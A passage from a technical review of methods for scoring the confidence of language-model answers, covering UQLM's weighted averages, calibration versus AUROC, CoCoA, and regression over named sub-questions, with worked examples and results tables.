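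Wang and colleagues propose adding up the token probabilities of all the sampled answers, so that several likely answers raise confidence together. On the full mixture, this gave an AUROC of 0.77, slightly better than the 0.75 for consistency. The method needs token probabilities, which BSDetector was designed to work without. Replacing them with each answer's share of the samples doesn't work, because the shares always add up to 1, so every question gets the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. Counting only answers that make up more than a quarter of the samples raises the AUROC to 0.73, still below that of ordinary consistency.

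## How UQLM averages many scores and tunes the weights

UQLM, an open-source Python toolkit from the American health care company CVS Health, lets developers choose which signals to combine and fit the weights to graded answers, whereas BSDetector always combines the same two signals. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) describes the method, a weighted average of any number of signals. With fitted weights, the average usually ranked answers better than any single signal did, but the fitting does not ensure that answers scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time.

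### Putting unlike signals on one scale

UQLM gives every signal a range from 0 to 1, with higher values for more confidence. Several signals already have that range:

- Exact match rate is the share of sampled answers identical to the original.
- Non-contradiction probability is BSDetector's similarity s, averaged over the samples.
- Length-normalized token probability is the L-th root of the product of the L token probabilities.
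- Minimum token probability is the probability of the least likely token.

An LLM judge rates an answer from 0 to 100, and UQLM divides the rating by 100. The judge's prompt includes two sample ratings: 4 for the answer that Benjamin Franklin was the first US president, and 99 for the answer that 2 + 2 is 4. The judge can be the model that wrote the answer or a different one.

Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers scatter in meaning, takes more work to convert. UQLM groups the original answer and its m samples into clusters whose members entail one another. If P(C) is the share of answers in cluster C, then

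SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

This is zero when all the answers share one meaning and ln(m + 1) when no two do, so UQLM uses the score

NSN = 1 − SE / ln(m + 1)

which it calls normalized semantic negentropy. Suppose a model answers the Suez Canal question 16 times, with 12 answers of 1869 and four of 1859. The entropy is 0.56, ln 16 is 2.77, and the score is 0.80. An even split of eight and eight would still score 0.75, although at most half of those answers can be right. The score is also the same whichever answer the user sees, so 1859 would get 0.80 too.

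A shared range therefore doesn't give the signals a shared meaning. A value of 0.75 can mean that three quarters of the samples match, that the samples split evenly between two meanings, or that a judge wrote "75". UQLM averages these numbers as they stand:

C = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. If the answer "1869" has an exact match rate of 0.80, a non-contradiction probability of 0.84, a minimum token probability of 0.70 and a judge's score of 0.95, weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 give 0.080 + 0.336 + 0.140 + 0.285, or about 0.84. As with BSDetector, a display of the four terms would be a faithful explanation of the number.

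### Two ways to tune the weights

Tuning the weights requires answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Bouchard and Chauhan describe two procedures. One looks for the weights that give the highest AUROC on the graded answers, then keeps those weights and looks for the best threshold for accepting an answer. AUROC changes only when two answers swap places in the ranking, so an optimizer has no smooth slope to follow. UQLM uses Optuna, a search library that tries many sets of weights and keeps the best.

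The other procedure chooses the weights and the threshold together to maximize F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In Bouchard and Chauhan's experiments, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the system accepts. Tuning the weights for AUROC can give different weights from tuning them for F1, which combines precision and recall. AUROC depends on how well the scores rank all the answers, including those that nobody would accept, while F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each answer falls.

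F1 can be misleading when a model is usually right. Accepting every answer gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the model's accuracy, so if a model is right 95% of the time, F1 is 0.97 without any error detection. The best F1 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on AI2-ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was also 0.97, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 1.00. A high F1 on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a confidence score finds mistakes.

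### How well tuned averages rank answers

Bouchard and Chauhan took 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks: GSM8K and SVAMP (math problems), CSQA and AI2-ARC (multiple choice), and NQ-Open and PopQA (factual questions with open answers). Four models each gave one original answer and 15 sampled answers per question. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation. They tuned the weights on four fifths of the answers, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been the test set.

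The tuned average had the highest AUROC in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and the highest F1 in 16. Half of those combinations involve GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are now of historical interest only. Google retired Gemini 1.0 Pro while the experiments were still running. The other two models are also well behind today's best. For them, the tuned average came first in nine of 12 cases on AUROC:

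| Benchmark | Gemini 1.5 Flash: best AUROC | GPT-4o: best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.79, tuned average | 0.73, tuned average |
| PopQA | 0.87, tuned average | 0.91, tuned average |
| GSM8K | 0.82, tuned average | 0.90, tuned average |
| SVAMP | 0.89, minimum token probability | 0.89, tuned average |
| CSQA | 0.79, tuned average | 0.84, tuned average |
| AI2-ARC | 0.93, length-normalized token probability | 0.86, length-normalized token probability |

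The main argument for tuning the weights is that the best single signal varied across the 24 combinations. It was a consistency measure in 11, a judge in eight and a token probability in five. GPT-3.5 judged GSM8K answers barely better than guessing, and in general, models that answered a benchmark well also judged other models' answers to it well.

Consistency signals improved with more samples as long as the samples varied. For GPT-4o on CSQA, their AUROC rose from 0.54–0.57 with one sample to 0.75–0.80 with 15. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, almost always gave the same answer when resampled on CSQA and AI2-ARC, with average exact match rates of 0.99 and 1.00. Its consistency signals had AUROCs of 0.46–0.56 on those datasets, and extra samples didn't help.

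In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) tested the weighted average and three more flexible ways of combining signals on somewhat newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best of the four methods beat the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings, often by a small margin. On programming problems, for example, its AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89, compared with 0.84 to 0.87 for the best signal. The comparison somewhat favored the single signals, because the researchers picked the best one using the test answers. The weighted average usually needed only 100 to 200 graded answers before it stopped improving.

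The tuned average could also do worse than one of its components. On OpenR1-Math, a set of math problems, P(True) alone had an AUROC of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the tuned average reached only 0.80. The search could have matched P(True) by giving it a weight of 1 and everything else 0. Either it didn't find good weights among so many signals, or it found weights that suited the tuning answers but not the test answers.

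### Why tuning for AUROC leaves the scale free

Suppose a judge gives every answer a score of 1.0, and a second signal gives some answers 0.9 and others 0.3. If the judge's weight is zero, the composite scores are 0.9 and 0.3. If its weight is 0.8, they are 0.98 and 0.86. Both sets of weights rank the answers the same way, so they have the same AUROC, and tuning for AUROC gives no basis for choosing between them. Tuning for F1 has the same problem, because the threshold can change with the scores. A threshold of 0.5 under the first weighting accepts the same answers as a threshold of 0.9 under the second.

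Real signals can come close to this extreme. The exact match rate for Gemini 1.5 Flash on AI2-ARC was almost always 1, so changing the weight on this signal could have shifted every displayed score while hardly affecting the ranking.

Besides AUROC and F1, Bouchard and Chauhan reported the accuracy of answers scoring above various thresholds. GPT-4o got 55% of the GSM8K problems right overall, but 81% of those where the best token-probability signal was above 0.6. This is useful for deciding which answers to send to a reviewer, but it doesn't test calibration, because the group above 0.6 mixes answers scored 0.65 with answers scored 0.99.

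Chauhan and colleagues measured calibration, and their results show how much it can differ from ranking performance. The table compares the weighted average tuned for AUROC with logistic regression, which combines scores by fitting its output to the observed rate of correct answers. SimpleQA and HotpotQA contain factual questions, BigMath contains math problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

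| Model and dataset | Model's accuracy | AUROC, average | AUROC, regression | ECE, average | ECE, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HotpotQA | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SimpleQA | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LiveCodeBench | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
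| GPT-4o, BigMath | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

In each row the two methods have the same AUROC to two decimal places, but the average's ECE is roughly two to six times that of regression. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same method gave an ECE of 0.04 on HotpotQA and 0.42 on SimpleQA, so checking calibration only on HotpotQA would have been badly misleading about the SimpleQA scores.

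The restriction on the weights makes this harder to fix. Because the weights add up to 1, the mean composite score lies between the lowest and highest means of the individual signals. If every signal is too high on average, as can happen on a hard dataset, the composite will also be too high on average under any permitted weights. Regression avoids this because it can add or subtract a constant.

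Chauhan and colleagues conclude that combining signals gives well-calibrated scores, with an ECE of at most 0.06 in every setting. That figure is for whichever of the four methods did best in each setting, while the weighted average had an ECE as high as 0.42.

### The calibration tool

UQLM now includes ScoreCalibrator, a tool for post-hoc calibration by Platt scaling or isotonic regression. CVS Health's *Confidence Score Calibration Demo* warns that raw scores may not be well-calibrated probabilities and shows how to convert them. The demo uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,500 questions from NQ-Open, with 1,000 for fitting and 500 for testing. A second language model grades the answers against an answer key.

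| 500 test answers | Mean score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.905 | 0.480 | 0.428 | 0.421 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.493 | 0.480 | 0.031 | 0.233 |

Calibration improved greatly, but the new score still carries little information about individual answers. Giving all 500 answers a score of 0.48 would produce a Brier score of 0.48 × 0.52, or 0.250, so the calibrated scores improve on a constant by only 0.017. The largest gap between score and accuracy in any bin fell only from 0.51 to 0.50, although a bin with very few answers could explain that.

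The demo calibrates only the length-normalized token probability, so it doesn't show how well the tool works on a tuned average. Its printed examples also can't all come from the same fitted function. Isotonic regression never lowers a score when the raw score rises, but a raw score of 0.989 becomes 0.634 in the training table, while a higher raw score of 0.998 becomes 0.579 in the test table. Most likely, someone reran part of the demo, so the demo is better evidence of how to use the tool than of how much it helps.

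### Averaging signals that are already calibrated

Calibrating each signal before averaging them can still leave the average miscalibrated. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and two perfectly calibrated signals each give every answer a score of either 0.8 or 0.2.

Suppose the signals are independent given correctness, meaning that among correct answers, and likewise among wrong ones, the value of one signal tells nothing about the other. Of the correct answers, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% get 0.8 from both signals. Of the wrong answers, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% do. The chance that an answer with two 0.8s is correct is therefore 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Multiplying odds gives the same result. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, two of them make 16 to 1, and 16/17 is 0.94. (When the base rate isn't one half, the calculation also has to correct for counting the base rate twice.)

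When both scores are 0.8, their average is also 0.8, which is too low because these answers are right 94% of the time. When both are 0.2, the average of 0.2 is too high because these answers are right 6% of the time. When one score is 0.8 and the other is 0.2, the average of 0.5 is correct. The two groups where the scores agree contain 68% of all answers, and the average is off by 0.14 in each, so the ECE is about 0.10.

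Now suppose the second signal copies the first. Two scores of 0.8 then provide no more evidence than one, so answers with those scores are right 80% of the time. The average, 0.8, is now correct, while multiplying the odds gives 0.94, which is too high. The table adds a third rule, multiplying the scores themselves.

| Rule | Both 0.8 | One of each | Both 0.2 | ECE if independent | ECE if copied |
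|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Multiply the odds | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Multiply the scores | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

All three rules rank the answers identically, so they have the same AUROC, which is 0.90 if the signals are independent and 0.80 if one is a copy. A developer therefore can't use AUROC to choose among them. Averaging independent signals is better than relying on one because it lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.131, although it raises ECE from 0 to 0.10.

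The failure of the average is an instance of a general theorem. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated, unless it puts all the weight on one forecast. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its values lie too far from 0 and 1. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera with an earlier version of the theorem from 1995.

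For two forecasts, a few lines of algebra are enough to see why. Let p and q be the forecasts, y the outcome (1 or 0), and m = wp + (1 − w)q their average, and write E for the mean over all answers. Calibration of p implies E[py] = E[p²], and the same holds for q. If m were calibrated too, E[my] would equal E[m²]. But expanding both sides gives

E[my] − E[m²] = w(1 − w) E[(p − q)²]

The right-hand side is positive unless w is 0 or 1 or the two forecasts always agree. The theorem's conditions rule out these exceptions, and the copied signal is an example of the last one. Because the difference is positive, accuracy tends to be above the average when the average is high and below it when the average is low, as in the example.

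The theorem shows that calibration has to come after averaging. Ranjan and Gneiting recommend recalibrating the average even when every input is calibrated, and they propose fitting a curve to do this. If the signals in the example above are independent, such a curve would turn 0.8 into 0.94 and 0.2 into 0.06. The theorem doesn't imply that UQLM's averages are underconfident, because UQLM's raw signals aren't calibrated, and averaging several overconfident signals can leave the result overconfident.

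### When signals repeat one another

Real signals usually fall between independence and copying. If the second signal in the example copied the first on half of the answers and was independent on the rest, answers with two 0.8s would be right 86% of the time. Neither averaging nor multiplying the odds would give that figure. To find it, the developer would need graded answers that show how often the signals are right together.

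Token-probability signals seem to overlap heavily. Chauhan and colleagues combined six of them, all calculated from the same answer, and the combination beat the best of the six in only 11 of 20 settings. Combinations of signals that need only the model's text, most of them measures of consistency, beat their best member in 19 of 20. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigMath, all six token-probability signals had an AUROC of 0.74, and combining them did not improve it. Readers of a breakdown that lists all six could mistake them for six separate pieces of evidence, though together they provide little more than one.

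Redundancy also makes the weights hard to interpret. If two signals are identical, giving each a weight of 0.25 produces the same composite score as giving one 0.5 and the other zero. A breakdown of the score would show two modest contributions in the first case and one large contribution in the second. Although both breakdowns would match the formula, neither would show how much the score depends on the evidence the two signals share.

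### Multiplying signals, as in CoCoA

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply signals instead of averaging them. Their method combines two measures of uncertainty, where higher values mean less confidence:

U = u_info × u_cons

Here u_info comes from token probabilities, for example the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, and u_cons is the average dissimilarity between the answer and the model's other samples. An answer with a probability of 0.68 has a u_info of 0.39. Its uncertainty is 0.039 if the average dissimilarity is 0.1, and 0.23 if it is 0.6.

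The product is large only when both measures are large. If all the samples have the same meaning, u_cons is zero and so is the total uncertainty, however improbable the tokens were. An error that the model repeats in every sample therefore gets an uncertainty score of zero. Vashurin and colleagues call multiplication a heuristic choice and justify it by its results.

They tested the method on question answering, translation and summarization with three small open-weight models, using the prediction-rejection ratio. This ratio is based on the average quality of the outputs that remain as the most uncertain ones are discarded, up to half of the total. Discarding at random gives a ratio of 0, and discarding in a perfect order gives 1. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, with the logarithm of the answer's probability as u_info, multiplying by dissimilarity raised the ratio from 0.41 to 0.45.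 Across all models, tasks and choices of u_info, adding the consistency term improved the average ratio in 53 of 54 comparisons.

The prediction-rejection ratio depends only on the order of the outputs, so these results are evidence of better ranking but don't test calibration. Multiplying the two terms also beat adding them, but the sum is not a fair stand-in for UQLM's average because it had no tuned weights and added a logarithm with no upper limit to a dissimilarity that can't exceed 1.

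U has no upper limit, so it needs rescaling before it can serve as a confidence score. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) clips the values, normalizes them across the dataset and subtracts the result from 1. An answer's score therefore depends partly on the other answers in the dataset, and a user reading "0.8" couldn't tell that from the score.

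UQLM also offers a signal called CoCoA, which Chauhan and colleagues define as length-normalized token probability times the similarity between the answer and the samples. This multiplies two confidences, whereas the original formula multiplies two uncertainties, and the difference matters when the signals conflict. Suppose the token-based confidence is 0.95 and the similarity is 0.2. Multiplying the confidences gives 0.19, so one doubtful signal is enough to lower the score. Multiplying the uncertainties, 0.05 and 0.8, gives 0.04, which is a confidence of 0.96, so one confident signal is enough to raise it. Chauhan and colleagues report that CoCoA was never the best signal in their tests, but they tested the product of confidences, so that result is weak evidence about the original formula.

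The calibration of their version of CoCoA varied with the difficulty of the questions. For GPT-4o on BigMath, where the model was right 40% of the time, CoCoA had an ECE of 0.17, compared with 0.30 for the tuned average. On HotpotQA, where the model was right 93% of the time, CoCoA had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the average. Multiplying numbers below 1 lowers the scores, which probably improved calibration on BigMath, where the model was often wrong, and worsened it on HotpotQA, where the model was nearly always right.

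## Ten named sub-questions combined by regression

Most of the signals that UQLM averages describe the model's behavior, such as how often its samples match, and provide little information about the case itself. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) asked a model ten yes/no sub-questions about each case and combined the answers by logistic regression, so a reader can understand each sub-question and see its answer and weight. The resulting score offered far more possible thresholds than a single stated confidence, but it usually ranked cases worse. Seeing exactly how the scores were calculated also didn't show which ones were wrong.

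### How the score is built

The tasks come from three benchmarks with two possible answers per case. BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage, and PubMedQA has yes/no questions about biomedical research. In MNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second. Sun and colleagues treat "does not entail" as the positive class in MNLI, so a score near 1 means the second sentence probably doesn't follow from the first.

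Each benchmark has ten sub-questions, each about one aspect of the decision. Those for MNLI have names such as semantic_entail, lexical_overlap and quantifier_mismatch. The model answers each sub-question in a separate call, giving a number from 0 to 1 and a short rationale, which the system logs. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading text against criteria, also uses one call per criterion, to keep the model from mixing up criteria or letting one judgment influence the next.

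Logistic regression turns the ten answers into a probability:

P(positive) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, each x is an answer, each w is a weight, and b is a constant called the intercept. The weights minimize log loss on graded examples, with a penalty on large weights. Unlike UQLM's weights, they can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. Temperature scaling then adjusts the result, using graded examples left out of the regression.

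Sun and colleagues compared this score with two alternatives. The first uses a single call in which the model picks a class and states its confidence c. They convert this to a probability of the positive class, which is c if the model chose the positive class and 1 − c if it chose the negative one. The second uses ten paraphrases of the original question and combines the ten converted confidences by the same kind of regression. It needs as many calls as the sub-questions but has no named criteria.

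The experiments covered nine models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Haiku 4.5, all well behind today's best. Two models often gave malformed responses on BoolQ, and excluding those results left 25 pairs of model and dataset. In each pair, 30% of the examples were held out for testing. MNLI and BoolQ had 1,000 examples each, so about 525 were used to fit the regression, 175 to fit the temperature and 300 for testing.

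### Many more thresholds

A company that automates confident decisions needs a threshold below which cases go to a human. A probability s of 0.1 indicates as much confidence in the predicted class as one of 0.9, so the threshold applies to the larger of s and 1 − s. Cases with the same value are either all automated or all sent to a human. Sun and colleagues counted the distinct values, or acceptance levels, in each test set.

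The single stated confidence had a median of six levels, with a range of 1 to 13. In the median pair, 58% of cases shared one level, so a company trying to automate the most confident 70% of cases would often have found no threshold that did so. With ten sub-questions, the median rose to 228 levels, and the largest group of tied cases shrank to 3%. The number of levels increased in 22 of the 25 pairs. The other three all involved GPT-5 nano, which had a single level under both methods.

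Newer models also use few distinct confidence values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for confidence from 0 to 100. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases, but only 79% of those answers were correct. On a scale from 0 to 20, every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, relative to the model's accuracy, than on the 0 to 100 scale. For GPT-5.2, this measure rose from 0.92 to 0.95.

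The increase from 6 to 228 levels is less impressive than it looks. The test sets contained about 267 to 300 cases, so 228 levels is close to one per case, and almost any weighted sum of ten varied numbers would produce that many. Random noise can also add levels. *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs* (Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues, 2025) added a small random amount to stated probabilities, which raised the number of distinct values from 15 to 18,673 and left ranking performance almost unchanged. Noise lets an operator split a group of tied cases, but the split is arbitrary.

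A better test is how many cases a system can automate while keeping errors below a fixed rate. Sun and colleagues set the limit at 5% and chose the best threshold for every method using the test data. The sub-questions allowed more automation than the single stated confidence in 11 of 25 pairs, but in the other 14 the extra thresholds brought no benefit at this limit. Adding noise to the stated confidence made no difference in 17 of the 18 pairs where they tried it, so the gains from the sub-questions probably came from real information.

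When Sun and colleagues simply asked for numbers with three decimal places, ranking got worse in all six pairs they tested. Beyazit and colleagues tried longer instructions, which raised one model's count of distinct values from 28 to 179 but cut its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.66. Token probabilities gave 46 to 91 distinct levels from a single call after temperature scaling, but only two of the nine models made them available.

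### Ranking and calibration

Sun and colleagues measured ranking by PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves. Here both refer to the positive class, so PR-AUC measures how well a score separates the two classes, not right answers from wrong ones. Perfect ranking scores 1, and random scores get roughly the share of positive cases, which was 0.62 to 0.66. These are averages over the models:

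| Method | BoolQ | MNLI | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stated confidence | 0.930 | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| Sub-questions, simple average | 0.844 | 0.462 | 0.813 |
| Sub-questions, regression | 0.857 | 0.912 | 0.835 |
| Paraphrases, simple average | 0.895 | 0.587 | 0.847 |
| Paraphrases, regression | 0.928 | 0.945 | 0.890 |

The regression on sub-questions beat the single stated confidence in only 4 of 25 pairs. It tied in the three with GPT-5 nano and lost in 18. Results for individual models varied widely:

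| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Single stated confidence | Sub-questions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MNLI | 0.66 | 0.799 | 0.905 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, MNLI | 0.77 | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.956 |
| GPT-4o mini, MNLI | 0.90 | 0.963 | 0.966 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o mini, BoolQ | 0.90 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.971 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MNLI | 0.72 | 0.851 | 0.776 | 0.901 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PubMedQA | 0.85 | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.790 |
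| Claude Haiku 4.5, BoolQ | 0.92 | 0.974 | 0.870 | 0.965 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, PubMedQA | 0.91 | 0.953 | 0.667 | 0.960 |

The sub-questions win only in the first four rows. Sun and colleagues conclude that combining many calls helps weak models and can hurt strong ones. The paraphrase results provide some evidence for this, with a correlation of −0.43 between a model's accuracy and its gain, though Sun and colleagues call the correlation exploratory because the pairs share models and datasets. Their conclusion fits the sub-question results less well. Two of the four wins came with GPT-4o mini, at about 90% accuracy, while the sub-questions lost on all three benchmarks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker models.

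PR-AUC as computed here probably favors the single stated confidence. GPT-5 nano gave every case the same confidence, which can't rank cases, yet its PR-AUC on PubMedQA was 0.811. That is halfway between 1 and 0.622, which is the model's accuracy and apparently also the share of positive cases. A constant score gets this result if the software draws a straight line between the two ends of the curve. Such lines can raise the PR-AUC of scores with many ties, so the count of 4 wins in 25 may understate how well the regression did.

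This problem should affect the comparison with paraphrases less, because both methods combine ten numbers and so should produce few ties. Paraphrases ranked better in 20 of 25 pairs, so the sub-questions' readable criteria came with worse ranking. For GPT-4.1 mini on PubMedQA, paraphrases scored 0.960, while the sub-questions scored little better than chance despite having 105 acceptance levels. The ten sub-questions were at fault there, since ten calls and a regression worked well with other inputs.

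Calibration improved more often than ranking did. The sub-question score had a lower ECE than the single stated confidence in 15 of 25 pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B on MNLI, ECE fell from 0.174 to 0.094. The comparison favors the sub-question score, because Sun and colleagues fitted it to graded examples but used the stated confidence as the model gave it. In the other ten pairs, the sub-question score was no better calibrated than the stated confidence, even after two rounds of fitting on the same dataset.

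Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) included the missing comparison in a similar experiment in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*. They trained classifiers on several confidence signals and the model's record on the 20 most similar graded questions. For GPT-4.1 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.322. The classifier cut this to 0.029, and temperature scaling of the stated confidence alone cut it to 0.016. On the harder SimpleQA, the classifier reached 0.040 but temperature scaling reached only 0.183. Temperature scaling did as well as or better than the classifier in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Some of the 15 improvements Sun and colleagues found might therefore have been achievable by temperature scaling the stated confidence from a single call.

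### Why regression was necessary here and weak in UQLM

On MNLI, averaging the sub-questions gave a PR-AUC of 0.462, well below what random scores would get. The answers contained information, but averaging used much of it in the wrong direction. Averaging treats every high answer as evidence for the positive class, but a high answer to semantic_entail suggests that the second sentence follows from the first, which is the negative class. Used alone in this way, semantic_entail classified only 26% of cases correctly. Reversing it would raise that to 74%, and a regression can do this by giving it a negative weight.

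When Sun and colleagues reversed the relevant sub-questions by hand before averaging, PR-AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.82 in their test, still below regression. Averaging also gives every sub-question equal weight, though some were more informative than others. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) finds the same equal weighting in most LLM judges that grade against a list of criteria, although those criteria are all worded so that meeting them counts in the response's favor.

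The average of the paraphrases also fell below chance on MNLI, which is harder to explain. All ten were supposed to ask the original question, so their answers should have agreed. Some rewordings may have swapped the meanings of yes and no. If so, part of the regression's advantage came from correcting for a mistake in the prompts.

UQLM's developers came to the opposite conclusion about regression. Bouchard and Chauhan mention in a footnote that they tried it and that most of the individual signals outperformed it, so they reported only the weighted average. They could do without regression because UQLM's signals all point the same way and so don't cancel out when averaged. The ability to assign negative weights, which made the MNLI score useful, was therefore of little benefit.

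The two studies also compared regression with different baselines. Sun and colleagues found it much better than averaging the same inputs, while Bouchard and Chauhan found it worse than most single signals. Regression did poorly against a single signal in Sun and colleagues' study too, losing to a single stated confidence in 18 of 25 pairs. The footnote gives no figures and doesn't mention calibration. In the later UQLM experiments, regression was far better calibrated than averaging, though both had the same AUROC.

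The choice of inputs seems to matter more than the choice between averaging and regression. Sun and colleagues left the single stated confidence out of their regression, although it was usually the better signal. Mbacke and colleagues used existing scores as inputs, and their classifier had a higher AUROC than the best of those scores in 11 of 12 cases. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) fits a regression to five signals but uses a single signal instead whenever that signal ranks the validation answers better. A score described as combining five signals may therefore depend on only one.

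### Two cases with almost the same explanation

Sun and colleagues publish two MNLI cases that test what the breakdown can show. Both come from GPT-4o mini, which gave "does not entail" a probability of 0.85 each time when asked directly. In case A, the first sentence does entail the second, and the sub-questions correctly lowered the score to 0.088. In case B it does not, and the same weights wrongly lowered the score to 0.13. Multiplying each weight by the model's answer gives that sub-question's contribution:

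| Sub-question | Weight | Answer, A | Contribution, A | Answer, B | Contribution, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| semantic_entail | −2.71 | 0.90 | −2.44 | 0.90 | −2.44 |
| lexical_overlap | −2.60 | 0.75 | −1.95 | 0.50 | −1.30 |
| negation_flip | −2.29 | 1.00 | −2.29 | 0.90 | −2.06 |
| subsequence | −1.21 | 0.80 | −0.97 | 0.90 | −1.09 |
| quantifier_mismatch | +1.63 | 0.90 | +1.47 | 0.90 | +1.47 |
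| Sum | | | −6.18 | | −5.42 |

These sums are on the logit scale, and the sigmoid function would turn them into 0.002 and 0.004. The actual scores, 0.088 and 0.13, have logits of −2.34 and −1.90. The sums are lower than these logits because the published table omits five of the ten sub-questions and the intercept. If the scores come straight from the regression, the missing terms add 3.84 in case A and 3.52 in case B. If the scores were temperature-scaled, the amounts depend on a temperature that the paper doesn't give for these cases. Either way, a reader can't reproduce the scores from the table, but could with the full set of weights and answers.

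Suppose the breakdown were complete. It would then be a faithful explanation, but it still couldn't establish that the score is calibrated:

1. The score is a fixed function of the ten answers, so the contributions and the intercept record exactly how the system produced it.
2. The correct label is not one of the inputs. Two cases with the same ten answers get the same score and the same breakdown, whatever their labels.
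3. Calibration depends on the labels.
4. The same set of breakdowns is therefore compatible with good calibration and with bad calibration.

Among 100 cases with the same sub-question answers as case B, the score of 0.13 is calibrated if 13 are positive and far too low if 40 are. The breakdowns are the same either way, so someone has to grade the cases to tell which is true. For the same reason, case B alone doesn't prove that the score is miscalibrated.

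One could object to the second premise that labels did enter the score, through the fitting of the weights. Fitting does provide a limited guarantee. At the minimum of the log loss, the derivative with respect to the intercept is zero, which means that

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for fitting example i and yᵢ is its label. The average score on the fitting examples therefore equals the share of positives among them, provided that the penalty on large weights doesn't apply to the intercept. The guarantee covers the overall average on those examples. It says nothing about cases scored 0.13 in particular, or about new cases. It also comes from the graded labels and the fitting method, neither of which appears in the breakdown of an individual score.

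### What the weights mean

Readers will take a negative weight to mean that a high answer is evidence against the positive class. Sun and colleagues say the signs are sensible, but they also report that only five to seven of the ten weights kept the same sign when they refitted the regression on ten different samples of the data. For the other three to five sub-questions, a display could correctly show that an answer lowered the score in one regression, even though the same answer would have raised it in an equally good one.

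The weight on negation_flip looks odd even without refitting. The name suggests a question about whether a negation reverses the meaning. If so, a high answer should point to non-entailment and the weight should be positive, but it is −2.29. In case A the model answered 1.00, although the first sentence entails the second. The sub-question may be coded the opposite way from what its name suggests, or the model may have answered it wrongly. The weight may also reflect overlap with other sub-questions.

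Overlapping inputs can make a weight misleading even when the fit is perfect. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example where one input is the signal plus a disturbance (x₁ = s + d) and the other is the disturbance alone (x₂ = d). Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1. Both inputs get weights of the same size, even though x₂ contains no information about s. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable.

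Sub-questions could easily behave like this. Suppose a model tends to agree with whatever it is asked, more so in some cases than in others. One sub-question measures real support plus this tendency, and another measures only the tendency. If support is 0.6 and the tendency is 0.3, the sub-questions score 0.9 and 0.3, and subtracting the second from the first recovers the support of 0.6. A breakdown would show that the second sub-question lowered the score by 0.3. The arithmetic is correct, but a reader would be wrong to treat that reduction as evidence against the answer.

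*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses such cases to dispute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. In its medical example, the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women. A model that subtracts the normal level for each sex diagnoses the disease more accurately, even though sex has no connection with the disease. More elaborate explanation methods don't necessarily avoid the problem. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), several popular methods return the weights when the model is linear.

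### How far an auditable breakdown helps

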